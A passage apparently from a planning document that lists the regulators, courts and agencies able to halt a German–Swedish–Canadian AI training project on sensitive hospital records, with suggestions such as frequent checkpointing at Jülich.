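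| German and Swedish data protection authorities | Order the partners to stop using or transferring records |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Do the same for any personal data that EuroHPC handles |
| EuroHPC's governing board, including the European Commission | Reject the proposal |
| EuroHPC's director | Give the time to an emergency or defence project |
| EU governments | Impose sanctions on a person or institution |
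| Forschungszentrum Jülich | Suspend accounts after a security breach |
| BAFA | Refuse a permit for a team member who needs one |
| German, Swedish and EU courts | Order a halt if somebody sues |
| Research network operators | Cut a connection to comply with sanctions |
| US Commerce Department | Block spare parts, updates or replacement chips |

The hospitals and data protection authorities are most likely to cause delays because the project depends on sensitive records and the law on AI models is unsettled. The US government is among the least likely to intervene, but if it refused an export licence, a German court couldn't force it to grant one.

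The team can prepare for some of this. Jülich could save a copy of the model every few hours during training, so that the team would lose hours of work instead of weeks if training were interrupted. If the German partner also holds the data agreements and the computing award in its own name, it could finish the training even if the Canadians lost their access.
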